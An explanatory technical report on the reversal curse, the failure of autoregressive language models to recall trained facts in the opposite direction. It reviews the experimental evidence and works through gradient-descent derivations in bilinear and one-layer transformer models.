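# Why gradient descent teaches small transformers to look up A-to-B pairs in one direction only

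## What the reversal curse is, and the model parts needed to explain it

The reversal curse is a language model's failure to answer a question that asks for a fact in the opposite direction from the one it was trained on. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they read text from left to right and predict each piece from the pieces before it. Suppose such a model trains on the made-up fact "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model can often supply the film when given the name, but it does not supply the name when given the film. The forward query follows the order of training, from name to film, and the reverse query goes from film to name.

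The Barrington sentence comes from Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), who named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama-1, which means they trained the finished models further on a small new dataset. All the facts in it were fictitious, so the models could not have learned them in earlier training. Thirty facts were written with the name before the description and another thirty with the description first, each in thirty paraphrases. A further thirty facts appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models had a chance to learn that such statements can be reversed.

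It did not help. On questions in the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 50.0% on the name-first facts and 96.7% on the description-first facts. The first score is lower partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. On questions in the opposite order, the model scored 0.0% and 0.1%.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, if training made the correct name more probable but not the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same dataset. They found no significant difference over twelve training runs, three for each of four model sizes. In several runs the random name was slightly more probable. Reverse accuracy also stayed at zero when they trained the smallest GPT-3 model on a larger dataset of 40,000 documents.

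They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the results on fictitious facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew which orderings were in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learned to avoid questions about private individuals.

Models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so the reversal curse is confined to facts they have to recall from their weights. When Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt with three worked examples, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it between 96.67% and 100% of the time. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model got almost all the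 reversals right with the whole training set in the prompt, and almost none after ordinary fine-tuning on the same documents.

A reverse query uses the inverse relation ("directed by" for "directed", "child of" for "parent of"), so its answer follows from the forward fact. Swapping the words in the sentence would not guarantee this, since "Alice likes Bob" does not imply "Bob likes Alice".

### Representing, learning and inferring the reverse

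Discussions of the reversal curse tend to mix up three claims: that a model can represent a fact in both directions, that it can learn the reverse direction when trained on it, and that it can learn the reverse direction from forward examples alone. Usually only the third is false.

Start with representation. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns any input text into a probability for every possible next word, and a text about the film is as good an input as a text about the director. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, puts this generally: the set of functions that transformers can compute favours neither direction. But nothing forces the two directions to agree, either. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, show why with a text of just two tokens, x1 followed by x2. Probability theory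 allows two ways of splitting up the probability of the pair:

p(x1, x2) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) = p(x2) · p(x1 | x2)

For true probabilities, p(x1) p(x2 | x1) equals p(x2) p(x1 | x2). A left-to-right model trains only on the first product. It computes p(x1 | x2) from a different input, and training does not enforce consistency between that result and the other probabilities. The model can therefore assign a high p(x2 | x1) and a very low p(x1 | x2).

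Models also learn the reverse easily when the training data contain it. Kitouni and colleagues trained models on pairs of made-up keys and values, each several tokens long. Standard training gave 100% accuracy from key to value and 0% from value to key. Adding copies that put the value before the key, but kept the tokens within each in their original order, solved the task. Adding copies reversed token by token did not improve the backward score, as expected, because this turns "Daphne Barrington" into "Barrington Daphne", which is not the correct answer. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used the same method on language models, reversing the training text while keeping names whole, and performance on reversal tasks improved greatly.

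The reverse direction does not seem harder to learn when the pairs are one-to-one. Sahasrabudhe trained a small GPT-2 model on 40,000 random pairs of eight-character strings, with direct training in each direction, and the final losses were identical. Both were a high 3.60 nats above the theoretical minimum (a nat is the unit of loss under the natural logarithm), so the model mastered neither direction, and the result shows only that they were equally difficult. The losses did differ when several strings shared one partner, but the backward task then has several right answers, which makes it a different problem.

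In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer transformer on 200 pairs of invented entities. The training data included both directions for 140 pairs and only one direction for the other 60. The model learned its training data almost perfectly, but on the missing direction of the 60 pairs it did no better than uniformly random guessing, even though the other 140 pairs showed that the two relations were inverses.

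The reversal curse has some exceptions. Lampinen and colleagues found some above-chance reversal after plain fine-tuning when the facts were connected to many related statements, possibly because those statements gave the model another way to reach the answer. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, got transformers to reverse held-out facts by representing each entity with its own learnable vector instead of a name spelled out in tokens. Many other reversal results are near zero, including the baseline in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on forward facts.

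*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, distinguishes availability from reachability. The reverse answer is available if the architecture can produce it, and reachable if an update made for one direction also takes effect when the question comes from the other. Training finds weights that answer both queries when the data include both directions. The explanation of the reversal curse must therefore lie in what training on forward examples does to the weights, not in what the model can express.

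### A model small enough to follow by hand

We can see what training does by reducing the Barrington fact to fit a model with only four tokens. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. Real models usually split a name into several tokens, but in the small models used in the theory, each entity is one token. The four tokens here are Daphne, Journey, directed and directed-by. The training data consist of one sentence, "Daphne directed Journey". The forward query is "Daphne directed", which should be continued with Journey, and the reverse query is "Journey directed-by", which should be continued with Daphne.

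The model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers (a vector). The simplest kind, a one-hot embedding, has as many numbers as there are tokens in the vocabulary, all zero except for a single 1. With four tokens, for example, Daphne is (1, 0, 0, 0) and Journey is (0, 1, 0, 0). Large models use embeddings with far fewer numbers than their vocabulary has tokens, and adjust them during training.

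From the embeddings of the input the model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary, which is its score as a candidate for the next position. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p(y) = exp(logit of y) / sum of exp(logit of v) over all tokens v

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. The cross-entropy loss, −log p(correct token), measures the model's error during training. It is zero when the model gives the correct token probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero.

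Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each adjustable number, and a step moves every number a little way against its slope. The slope for a token y's logit is p(y) − 1 if y is the correct token and p(y) otherwise. Suppose the logits themselves are the adjustable numbers, all four start at 0 on the forward query, and the step size is 1.

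| Candidate next token after "Daphne directed" | Probability before | Slope | Logit after one step | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journey | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.475 |
| Daphne | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.175 |
| directed | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.175 |
| directed-by | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.175 |

The loss falls from 1.39 to 0.74. Further steps raise Journey's logit and lower the other three, by smaller amounts as p(Journey) approaches 1. In an actual model, the logits are outputs, and training adjusts the weight matrices that produce them. The chain rule of calculus uses the slopes for the logits to compute the slopes for those weights.

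Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from several input tokens. An attention layer does this with four matrices, two of which, the query and key matrices, determine how much each token counts. The query matrix turns the embedding of the last token, here "directed", into a query vector. The key matrix turns the embedding of each input token into a key vector. The inner product of the query and a key (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) gives that token's score. A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. If "Daphne" and "directed" score equally, each gets a weight of one half.

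The other two matrices determine what each token contributes. The value matrix turns the token's embedding into a value vector, the layer averages the value vectors using the attention weights, and the output matrix maps the average back into the space of embeddings. The logit of Journey is the inner product of the result with a vector for Journey, which may be the same vector the model uses when it reads Journey as input or a separate one.

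In these small models every operation after the attention weights is a multiplication or a sum, apart from a rescaling in some versions. The matrices can therefore be multiplied together in advance. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, do this to get a table with one number for each pair of tokens. Each number is an effective weight, the logit contribution from one input token to one output token. Writing w(Daphne → Journey) for the entry from Daphne to Journey, and leaving out any rescaling, the logit of Journey on the forward query is

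½ · w(Daphne → Journey) + ½ · w(directed → Journey)

when attention is equal. Now add more directors and more films to the vocabulary. The entry for "directed" can raise the score of films in general, but it is the same whoever the director is. The fact about Daphne has to sit in w(Daphne → Journey). On the reverse query the entry that matters is w(Journey → Daphne), a different cell of the table. With one-hot embeddings and large enough matrices the two cells can take any values at all, which is the claim about representation in its most concrete form. The finding that the correct name is no likelier than a random one also has a simple counterpart here: w(Journey → Daphne) is no larger than the weight from Journey to any other director.

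In each fact, the source is the token or entity given as input in training (Daphne), and the target is the one the model is trained to predict (Journey). This report follows *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) in keeping these names fixed when the question is reversed, so the reverse query gives the target and asks for the source.

A never-target token appears in training only as input, never as the token to be predicted. Daphne is one in the toy data. The term is a little too strong for ordinary text, because a left-to-right model is also trained to predict the opening words of a sentence. Daphne would be a target there, but never one that follows her film. The role still visibly affects large models. In the Gemini experiment of Lampinen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model had to choose the right name from four options, so guessing would have scored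 about 25%. It scored near zero because it always chose wrong names that had been targets in training, regardless of the description.

### The candidate causes

Berglund and colleagues sketched an explanation but mostly left the question to later work. They suggested that an update on "A is B" may store information about B in the model's representation of A. It would be sensible for the same update to store information about A with B, but the update is "myopic" because it depends on the logits for B given A, and not on any future need to predict A from B. Later work has developed this idea and added two competing explanations.

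- The cross-entropy gradient: the loss on a forward example depends only on predicting the target from the source, so training raises the effective weight from A to B without raising the one from B to A, a state that Zhu and colleagues call weight asymmetry.
- The structure of the embeddings: whether a forward update also changes the reverse weight depends on how far the vectors of different tokens overlap, and on whether a token has the same vector as input and as output.
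- A failure of binding: the model forms one representation of an entity as the subject it reads about and another as the object it predicts, and, as Wang and Sun conjecture, does not connect the two.

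## How one gradient step changes a bilinear model

The smallest model that shows the reversal curse has a single matrix of weights. Zhu and colleagues call it a bilinear model and treat it as a one-layer transformer cut down to an input of one token, which leaves attention nothing to do. A fact is then just a pair such as "Daphne Journey", with no word for the relation. Each token has a fixed embedding of d numbers, and the model uses the same embedding whether the token is the input or a candidate for the output. For an input x and a candidate y, the logit is

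l(y | x) = xᵀ Θ y

Training changes only Θ, a d-by-d matrix. The logit is the sum, over all i and j, of the i-th entry of x times the entry of Θ in row i and column j times the j-th entry of y. The logit is also the effective weight from x to y, since the model has no other parts.

Two slopes give the gradient. Raising the entry of Θ in row i and column j by a small amount raises the logit of a candidate v by that amount times xᵢvⱼ. The matrix of all these products is the outer product xvᵀ. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is again p(v | x) − 1 for the correct token and p(v | x) for the others. Multiplying the two, adding up over all candidates and stepping downhill with step size η gives

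Θ ← Θ + η x (y − p̄)ᵀ, where p̄ = sum of p(v | x) · v over all tokens v

Here p̄ is the mean embedding, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The update has the source on the left and the prediction error, y − p̄, on the right. As the model's probability for y approaches 1, p̄ approaches y and the update approaches zero.

The same form also appears outside work on the reversal curse. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any set of input-output token pairs with fixed embeddings, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss produces a weighted sum of outer products, plus a remnant of the initial matrix. Each combination of input and output token has its own coefficient in the sum. Training on "Daphne Journey" changes only the coefficients with Daphne as input, so the coefficient for Journey as input and Daphne as output stays the same, whatever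 the embeddings are. Any effect on the reverse query must therefore come from overlap between embeddings when the model applies the matrix.

### One step with one-hot tokens

One-hot embeddings do not overlap. Suppose there are four tokens (Daphne, Journey, a second director and a second film), Θ starts at zero, and η is 1. Every probability is then 0.25, so y − p̄ is (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25). Multiplying by Daphne's one-hot vector puts these numbers in Daphne's row of Θ.

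| Input | to Daphne | to Journey | to director 2 | to film 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daphne | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Journey | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| director 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| film 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given Daphne, the probability of Journey rises to about 0.475, as in the earlier example. Given Journey, the model uses the second row, which is still all zeros, so the probability of Daphne stays at 0.25. This is an example of weight asymmetry, since the first step sets the Daphne-to-Journey weight to 0.75 but leaves the Journey-to-Daphne weight at 0. A second step on the same pair raises the forward probability to about 0.65 and again leaves the second row unchanged.

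Jeon and colleagues proved that under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, more training moves the forward probability toward 1 but leaves the reverse probability at exactly one divided by the vocabulary size. The gap between Journey's logit and any other token's cannot level off, because it keeps growing as long as the other token has some probability left. The reverse probability stays fixed because the forward loss does not depend on Journey's row.

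The reverse query can do no better than chance here, because Daphne is never a target and a training step raises only the target's entry. Suppose the data also contain a pair with Journey as the source and film 2 as the target, perhaps because one is the sequel of the other. One step on that pair raises film 2's entry in Journey's row and lowers all the others, so the probability of Daphne drops to 0.175.

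A different optimizer would not help either. Muon, which some developers now use to train large models, replaces the gradient with a matrix that has the same principal directions but equal strength in each. *When and How Does Muon Precondition?* (2026) derives Muon's update for a model of this kind with orthogonal embeddings. An input absent from the batch contributes only zeros to the gradient, and Muon's rescaling leaves them at zero. Adam, which rescales each entry separately, also leaves them at zero.

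### Random embeddings and what leaks through

Zhu and colleagues draw the d numbers of each embedding independently from a normal distribution with variance 1/d, rather than using one-hot embeddings. Such vectors have length close to 1, and the inner product of two different ones is typically about 1/√d in size, or about 0.031 for d = 1,024. Because the vectors are nearly but not exactly orthogonal, a forward update also slightly affects the reverse query.

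Putting the update into the formulas for the two logits gives

change in forward logit = η (x·x) ((y − p̄)·y)

change in reverse logit = η (y·x) ((y − p̄)·x)

The first factor is about 1 in the forward direction and about ±0.031 in the reverse direction. The next table repeats the four-token example with an overlap of 1/32 between Daphne and Journey, all other overlaps zero, and all lengths exactly 1.

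| Overlap x·y | Change in forward logit | Change in reverse logit | Forward probability | Reverse probability | Reverse probability once forward reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one-hot) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| +1/32 | 0.74 | −0.007 | 0.471 | 0.248 | 0.24 |
| −1/32 | 0.76 | +0.009 | 0.479 | 0.252 | 0.26 |

A positive overlap makes the reverse answer less likely. When the embedding of Journey points slightly towards that of Daphne, the model responds to the query "Journey" a little as it would to the query "Daphne". This makes the wrong answer, Journey, slightly more likely and takes a little probability from Daphne.

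With thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, p̄ starts close to zero, so the reverse logit gains about (x·y)², or 0.001, against about 1 for the forward logit. This gain is positive, but the logit of an unrelated name z changes by (x·y)(y·z), which is typically about as large and may have either sign. The right name therefore gets no reliable lead over the wrong ones, which matches what Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3.

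### Gradient alignment

The gradients of the two losses put these effects into one number. Let θ stand for all the weights of a model. After a small forward step, the reverse loss is

L_rev(θ − η∇L_fwd) = L_rev(θ) − η ⟨∇L_rev, ∇L_fwd⟩ + terms of order η²

The inner product in the middle is the gradient alignment. If it is positive, a small enough step on the forward fact also lowers the reverse loss. If it is zero, the step does nothing for the reverse query to first order. In the bilinear model the forward gradient is −x(y − p̄ₓ)ᵀ and the reverse gradient is −y(x − p̄ᵧ)ᵀ, where p̄ₓ and p̄ᵧ are the mean embeddings for the inputs x and y. Their inner product is

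(x·y) · ((y − p̄ₓ)·(x − p̄ᵧ))

With one-hot tokens, the inner product of the forward and reverse gradients is exactly zero because x·y is zero. In the two random cases in the table, it is −0.007 and +0.008, while the inner product of the forward gradient with itself is about 0.75. The corresponding cosines are roughly −0.01 and +0.01, so the two gradients are close to perpendicular.

This formula involves two of the candidate causes, the loss and the embeddings. Zhu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the cross-entropy loss combined with unconstrained optimization, and the loss does explain why the forward gradient has x on the left and the reverse gradient has y. But the gradients are nearly perpendicular only because x·y is small, which is a property of the embeddings. In this model x·y never changes because the embeddings are fixed, but in real models training usually changes the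 embeddings too.

Jeon and colleagues measured alignment in masked diffusion models, as a cosine over all trainable parameters, and found that it was positive throughout training rather than near zero. A masked model can learn to fill in Daphne from a sentence in which Journey is visible, and this trains the same weight that the reverse query uses.

### Theorems 1 and 2

Zhu and colleagues prove their theorems for the same kind of dataset as in their transformer experiment. From a vocabulary of m tokens, they pick n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), which might be authors and their books. The training data contain every pair in both orders except the first, which appears only as (x₁, y₁). The test is to predict x₁ from y₁. The training loss L is the average over the 2n − 1 training sequences, and the reverse loss L_rev is −log p(x₁ | y₁). They train the model by gradient flow.

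Theorem 1 compares how far the two losses have fallen. For any ε between 0 and 1, if d is large enough then with high probability, at every time t,

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the training loss has fallen to a thousandth of its initial value. The reverse loss must then be at least 0.001^0.01, or about 93%, of its initial value. If ε is 0.1, this lower bound drops to about 50%.

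Theorem 2 restates this with fixed thresholds. For any training loss c, however small, and any reverse loss C below log(m/2), if d is large enough, then with high probability the reverse loss is still at least C when the training loss first reaches c. A loss of log(m/2) corresponds to a probability of 2/m, twice that of a uniform guess. So the model can fit its training data arbitrarily closely while the probability it assigns to the correct reverse answer stays close to chance.

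Both theorems restrict the starting value of Θ. Its entries are either random with standard deviation σ at most 1/(100 ln(64m²/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability of failure, or pretrained values that give every correct answer a probability between 1/(2m) and 2/m. In both cases the model starts within a factor of two of uniform guessing on the pairs it is about to learn.

The second option is meant to cover fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a model that has initially learned the concept of reversal will not extend it to new facts. This is true of the bilinear model, but the model's assumptions nearly guarantee it. How much an update on one pair affects another depends on the embeddings and the current probabilities, and pretraining cannot change the embeddings. It can only change the starting Θ, to which the new updates are added. In a deep network, pretraining may produce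 representations that change how an update on one pair affects another, and the theorem does not apply to that case.

### The proof, and how large d must be

The proof uses the fact that the inner product of two outer products abᵀ and cdᵀ is (a·c)(b·d). With nearly orthogonal embeddings, this is close to 1 if the two outer products are the same and close to 0 otherwise. Both the training gradient and the reverse gradient are sums of such outer products. Every term of the reverse gradient has y₁ on the left, whereas no term of the training gradient does, because y₁ is never an input in training. The two gradients therefore share no terms, so Zhu and colleagues can bound their alignment by a small constant times the sizes of the two gradients. Because the embeddings are fixed, the same bound holds throughout training.

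The training loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The reverse loss can fall only at a rate proportional to the product of the small constant, the reverse loss itself, and the bound on the remaining training loss. This rate therefore shrinks as the model fits its data. Summing it over time shows that the reverse loss falls no faster than a very small power of 1/t, and combining the two results to eliminate t gives Theorem 1.

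The condition on the dimension is severe. The formal version of Theorem 1 requires

d ≥ 10⁶ n⁴ m² log⁴(2m) log(64m²n²/δ) / ε²

For a vocabulary of four tokens forming two pairs, with ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about five trillion dimensions. With one-hot tokens, four dimensions are enough to produce the effect exactly. The number is so large because the proof has to allow for the worst case, where the small overlaps between all the facts and all the candidate answers push in the same direction. Random overlaps have different signs and would mostly cancel.

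Near-orthogonality requires far fewer dimensions. To keep all overlaps among m random vectors below a chosen level, d has to grow only with the logarithm of m. Zhu and colleagues report that, in practice, the reversal curse also requires only a d of this size. They trained GPT-2-style transformers of several depths with embedding dimensions much smaller than the vocabulary, and the reversal curse appeared in all of them. After 3,000 passes through the data, the cosine similarity between the embeddings of most pairs of different entities was still close to zero. The experiments do not test the theorem directly because the models had multiple layers, but they suggest that near-orthogonality matters even without the trillions of dimensions.

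Theorem 1 requires d to be far larger than the number of tokens, but large models store more facts than they have dimensions. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026) study this second case in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, using a similar matrix with random embeddings drawn separately for inputs and outputs. The matrix could hold at most d associations with orthogonal embeddings, but with random ones the limit is around d², ignoring logarithmic factors. Gradient descent approaches that limit after enough steps. When the matrix stores this many facts, overlaps between their embeddings add considerable noise to every query, including the reverse one. With random embeddings, that noise doesn't favour the right reverse answer over the wrong ones, so there is little reason to expect that storing more facts would fix the reversal curse.

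### Reading the matrix through its transpose

The forward fact does contain the information needed for the reverse query. In the one-hot table, Journey's column holds 0.75 next to Daphne and zeros elsewhere. If the model could use that column as its logits when given Journey, it would answer Daphne with probability 0.41 after a single step. Reading columns instead of rows means replacing Θ with its transpose, and for any embeddings

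yᵀ Θᵀ x = xᵀ Θ y

so the reverse pair would get exactly the logit that training gave the forward pair. Bart Kosko's bidirectional associative memory, a neural network from 1988, works like this: it uses one set of connections in both directions. A transformer does not. It always multiplies the input into the same side of its weights, and training on forward examples gives it no reason to build a transposed copy.

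There is evidence that models which avoid the reversal curse have something like this structure. In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 206 million parameters on facts about 1,000 invented families. The relations were husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. For half of the families, they withheld every father and mother fact and tested whether the models could infer them. All the models fitted the training data perfectly. Models trained with little weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, could not infer the withheld facts. With more weight decay, some runs still failed and others inferred them almost perfectly, depending on the random seed.

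They then compared a model that had failed with one that had succeeded. For each relation, they fitted a matrix M so that sᵀMo was close to 1 when the relation held between the people s and o, using the network's internal vectors as embeddings. In the successful model, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives with high accuracy in the middle layers, but in the failed model it did poorly in every layer. The researchers fitted these matrices themselves, so the result does not show that the network computes a transpose. The task was also easier than a pure reversal, because a father can be inferred from a son fact and a husband fact, and the parents' names had been targets in the husband and wife facts.

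Kim, Kim and colleagues also tested fine-tuning directly. They changed one husband fact at a time by training on the new version, then checked whether the matching wife fact and the related parent and child facts changed too. These facts mostly changed in models with the bilinear structure but almost never in models without it, even though the edit itself succeeded there. So a forward update can change the reverse answer if earlier training has shaped the representations in the right way, which can't happen when the embeddings are fixed. The models were trained from scratch on clean synthetic data, and it is an open question whether large pretrained models have the same structure.

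### Forcing the matrix to be symmetric

A cruder remedy is to require Θ to be symmetric, so that the weight from Daphne to Journey always equals the weight from Journey to Daphne. Half of each update then goes to the mirror-image cells. After one step in the one-hot example, both weights are 0.375. The forward probability rises from 0.25 to 0.36, and the reverse probability from 0.25 to 0.33. The gradient alignment, which was zero, is now 0.28.

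A symmetric matrix would cure the reversal curse by reversing every association the model learns. Zhu and colleagues describe the same problem with a loss function that treats both directions alike, since a model trained on "John is tall" might also learn "tall is John". With a symmetric matrix, each training sentence that calls someone tall would raise the probability of that person's name after "tall", where it would compete with the words that belong there.

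It also makes some sets of facts impossible to store. One example is that rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The model answers correctly for rock only if the rock-scissors weight exceeds the rock-paper weight, for scissors only if the scissors-paper weight exceeds the rock-scissors weight, and for paper only if the rock-paper weight exceeds the scissors-paper weight. No three numbers satisfy all three conditions, but an unconstrained matrix over one-hot tokens can easily store these facts.

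Researchers met this problem earlier with knowledge graphs, which store facts as subject, relation and object. RESCAL (2011) scores each fact with a bilinear formula that uses a separate matrix for each relation. DistMult (2015) saves parameters by keeping only the diagonal of each matrix. A diagonal matrix is symmetric, so DistMult gives a fact the same score when its subject and object are swapped. *A Non-commutative Bilinear Model for Answering Path Queries in Knowledge Graphs* (2019) calls this a severe limitation, because most real relations are not symmetric. *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning* (2017) gives "older" and "part of" as examples.

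The right constraint would depend on the relation. For example, the matrix for "directed by" should be the transpose of the matrix for "directed", and neither has to be symmetric. Zhu and colleagues consider a general version that keeps training within the set of weights where learning one direction of a relation also strengthens the other. They judge that finding this set in a general language model is extremely hard even for one pair of relations, let alone imposing such a constraint for all of them.

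## The proof for a one-layer transformer, and what it assumes

The bilinear model has no token for the relation between two entities. Zhu and colleagues add such tokens in their second model, a one-layer transformer trained on three-token sentences. The sentence "A → B" consists of the source, a token for the forward relation, and the target. "B ← A" states the same fact in the opposite order, with a token for the inverse relation. In the running example, these are "Daphne directed Journey" and "Journey directed-by Daphne".

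Each entity belongs to exactly one pair. The training data contain both sentences for some pairs, only "A → B" for others, and only "B ← A" for the rest. The model is tested on the missing sentences. The pairs with both sentences give the model a chance to learn that → and ← are inverses. The proof treats both kinds of incomplete pair alike, so what follows uses a pair that appears in training only as "A → B".

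### The model and its two merged matrices

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed this model in *Scan and Snap* to study how attention changes during training. The last token of the input, which they call the query token, sets the attention weights of the earlier tokens. The layer uses those weights to average the earlier tokens, leaving out the query token. It then rescales the average to length 1 and multiplies it by a matrix Y to get the logits.

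Y has a row and a column for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary, and its entry in row A and column B is the effective weight from A to B. A second matrix of the same size, Z, holds the attention scores. In terms of the usual parts of a transformer,

Y = U W_Vᵀ Uᵀ and Z = U W_Q W_Kᵀ Uᵀ / √d

where the rows of U are the token embeddings, and W_V, W_Q and W_K are the value, query and key matrices. There is no separate output matrix. U appears on both sides of W_V, so the model uses tied embeddings.

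In the proof, however, gradient descent trains Y and Z directly, as if each entry were a separate weight, rather than U and the W matrices. The embeddings, which Zhu and colleagues describe as effectively one-hot, then drop out of the analysis, so it makes no difference whether they are tied. Y and Z both start at zero, so at first the model gives every token a probability of 1/M.

### From the gradient to Theorem 3

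Lemma 1, which Zhu and colleagues take from Tian and colleagues, gives the gradients of both matrices. For one training sentence, Y changes at the rate

η_Y f (x − α)ᵀ

Here η_Y is the learning rate, f is the rescaled average of the earlier tokens' one-hot vectors, x is the one-hot vector of the correct next token, and α is the vector of the model's current probabilities. This update has the same form as the bilinear update.

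In "A → B", the relation token is the query token, so A is the only token left to average. A's attention weight is therefore 1 whatever its score, and f is A's one-hot vector. The update changes only A's row of Y, as in the bilinear model with one-hot tokens. Because changing A's score doesn't change its attention weight, the gradient of Z is zero, and Z stays at zero throughout training.

Proposition 4.2 follows directly. If the input is x₁ followed by x₂, then

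p(x | x₁, x₂) = exp(Y entry from x₁ to x) / sum of exp(Y entry from x₁ to v) over all tokens v

It remains to work out how A's row grows, which is the subject of Lemma 2. Only one training sentence starts with A, so each pass through the data updates this row once. The wrong answers all have equal entries, by symmetry. Let g be the gap between the entry for B and the entry for any wrong answer. Each update increases g by

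η_Y M / (M − 1 + exp(g))

At first the increase is about η_Y per update. Once exp(g) is much larger than M, it shrinks to about η_Y M / exp(g), so g then grows only logarithmically with the number of updates. Lemma 2 shows that with N training sentences and one sentence per step, the weight from A to B after t steps is at least of order ln(M η_Y t / N), once t exceeds roughly N ln(M) / η_Y. The other entries in A's row are slightly negative. B's row is still zero, because no training sentence starts with B.

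The next table works this out for a vocabulary of 800 tokens and a learning rate of 0.1.

| Updates to A's row | Weight from A to B | Every other weight from A | Probability of B after "A →" | Weight from B to A | Probability of A after "B ←" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.00125 |
| about 77 | 6.7 | −0.008 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.00125 |
| about 1,100 | 11.3 | −0.014 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.00125 |
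| about 10,100 | 13.6 | −0.017 | 0.999 | 0 | 0.00125 |

Theorem 3 turns the weights into probabilities. For some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large t,

p(B | A →) ≥ 1 − (M − 1)(M η_Y t / N)^(−c)

p(A | B ←) ≤ 1/M

The forward probability therefore tends to 1, while the proof shows that the reverse probability stays at chance, exactly 1/M.

The forward half of Theorem 3 requires M to be much larger than 100 and the learning rate to be below 1 but well above M^(−0.99). The reverse half requires only that no training sentence starts with B, and it holds at every step for any learning rate. It would also hold for any other loss computed from the forward query, such as squared error, because B's row doesn't affect the answer to that query. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that cross-entropy in particular causes the one-way lookup.

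The reverse half depends little on starting from zero. With a different starting matrix, B's row would keep its initial values, so the reverse probability would stay where it began. In this model, any knowledge of the reverse fact must be present before training on the forward fact begins.

Tian and colleagues had to assume long inputs, a much higher learning rate for Y than for Z, and only weak overlap between the inputs of different facts. Zhu and colleagues drop all three assumptions for three-token sentences, because there is only one token to attend to. Jeon and colleagues simplify the proof further by using the source as the whole input, with no relation token.

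### The relation token has no effect

The relation token, x₂, does not appear on the right-hand side of Proposition 4.2, so once the model has learned "Daphne directed Journey", it also answers "Daphne directed-by" with Journey, at the same probability. The test doesn't detect this mistake because each entity starts at most one training sentence. If Daphne had directed one film and another director had made a documentary about her, both facts would have to be stored in the same row, and their probabilities could not both approach 1.

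The pairs trained in both directions therefore do not help in the test. Each pair updates only its own two rows, so the held-out probability would be 1/M however many such pairs there were. To apply a rule of inversion, the model would have to use an entity differently after ← than after →, but this model treats the two tokens the same. No setting of Y and Z would let it apply the rule, so Theorem 3 cannot show that transformers fail to infer the rule from examples.

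The result would hold even without this omission. Most transformers have a residual connection, which adds a token's own vector to the layer's output, and Tian and colleagues describe how to use one to include the query token. The logits for "B ←" would then be the sum of B's row and the row of ←, up to a common rescaling. B's row would still be zero, since B never starts a training sentence. In the row of ←, training raises the entries for tokens that have followed ← and lowers all the others, including A's, because A is a never-target token. The probability of A would therefore fall below 1/M.

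So a residual connection would make the result slightly worse. It would let the model learn what sort of token follows ←, but the row of ← is the same for every B, so it cannot pick out the right partner. The Gemini model that Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned behaved similarly, repeatedly choosing names that had been targets in training. To reverse a fact, a model has to use the entity differently depending on the relation token, and adding two rows together is not enough for that. Networks with more layers after the attention can do this, but experiments are needed to show whether they learn to.

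### When attention has a choice

Attention starts to matter when the relation is two tokens long. In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues analyse sentences of the form "A R₁ R₂ B", where R₁ and R₂ together express a relation that is its own inverse, such as "is the friend of". R₂ is now the query token, and A and R₁ share the attention.

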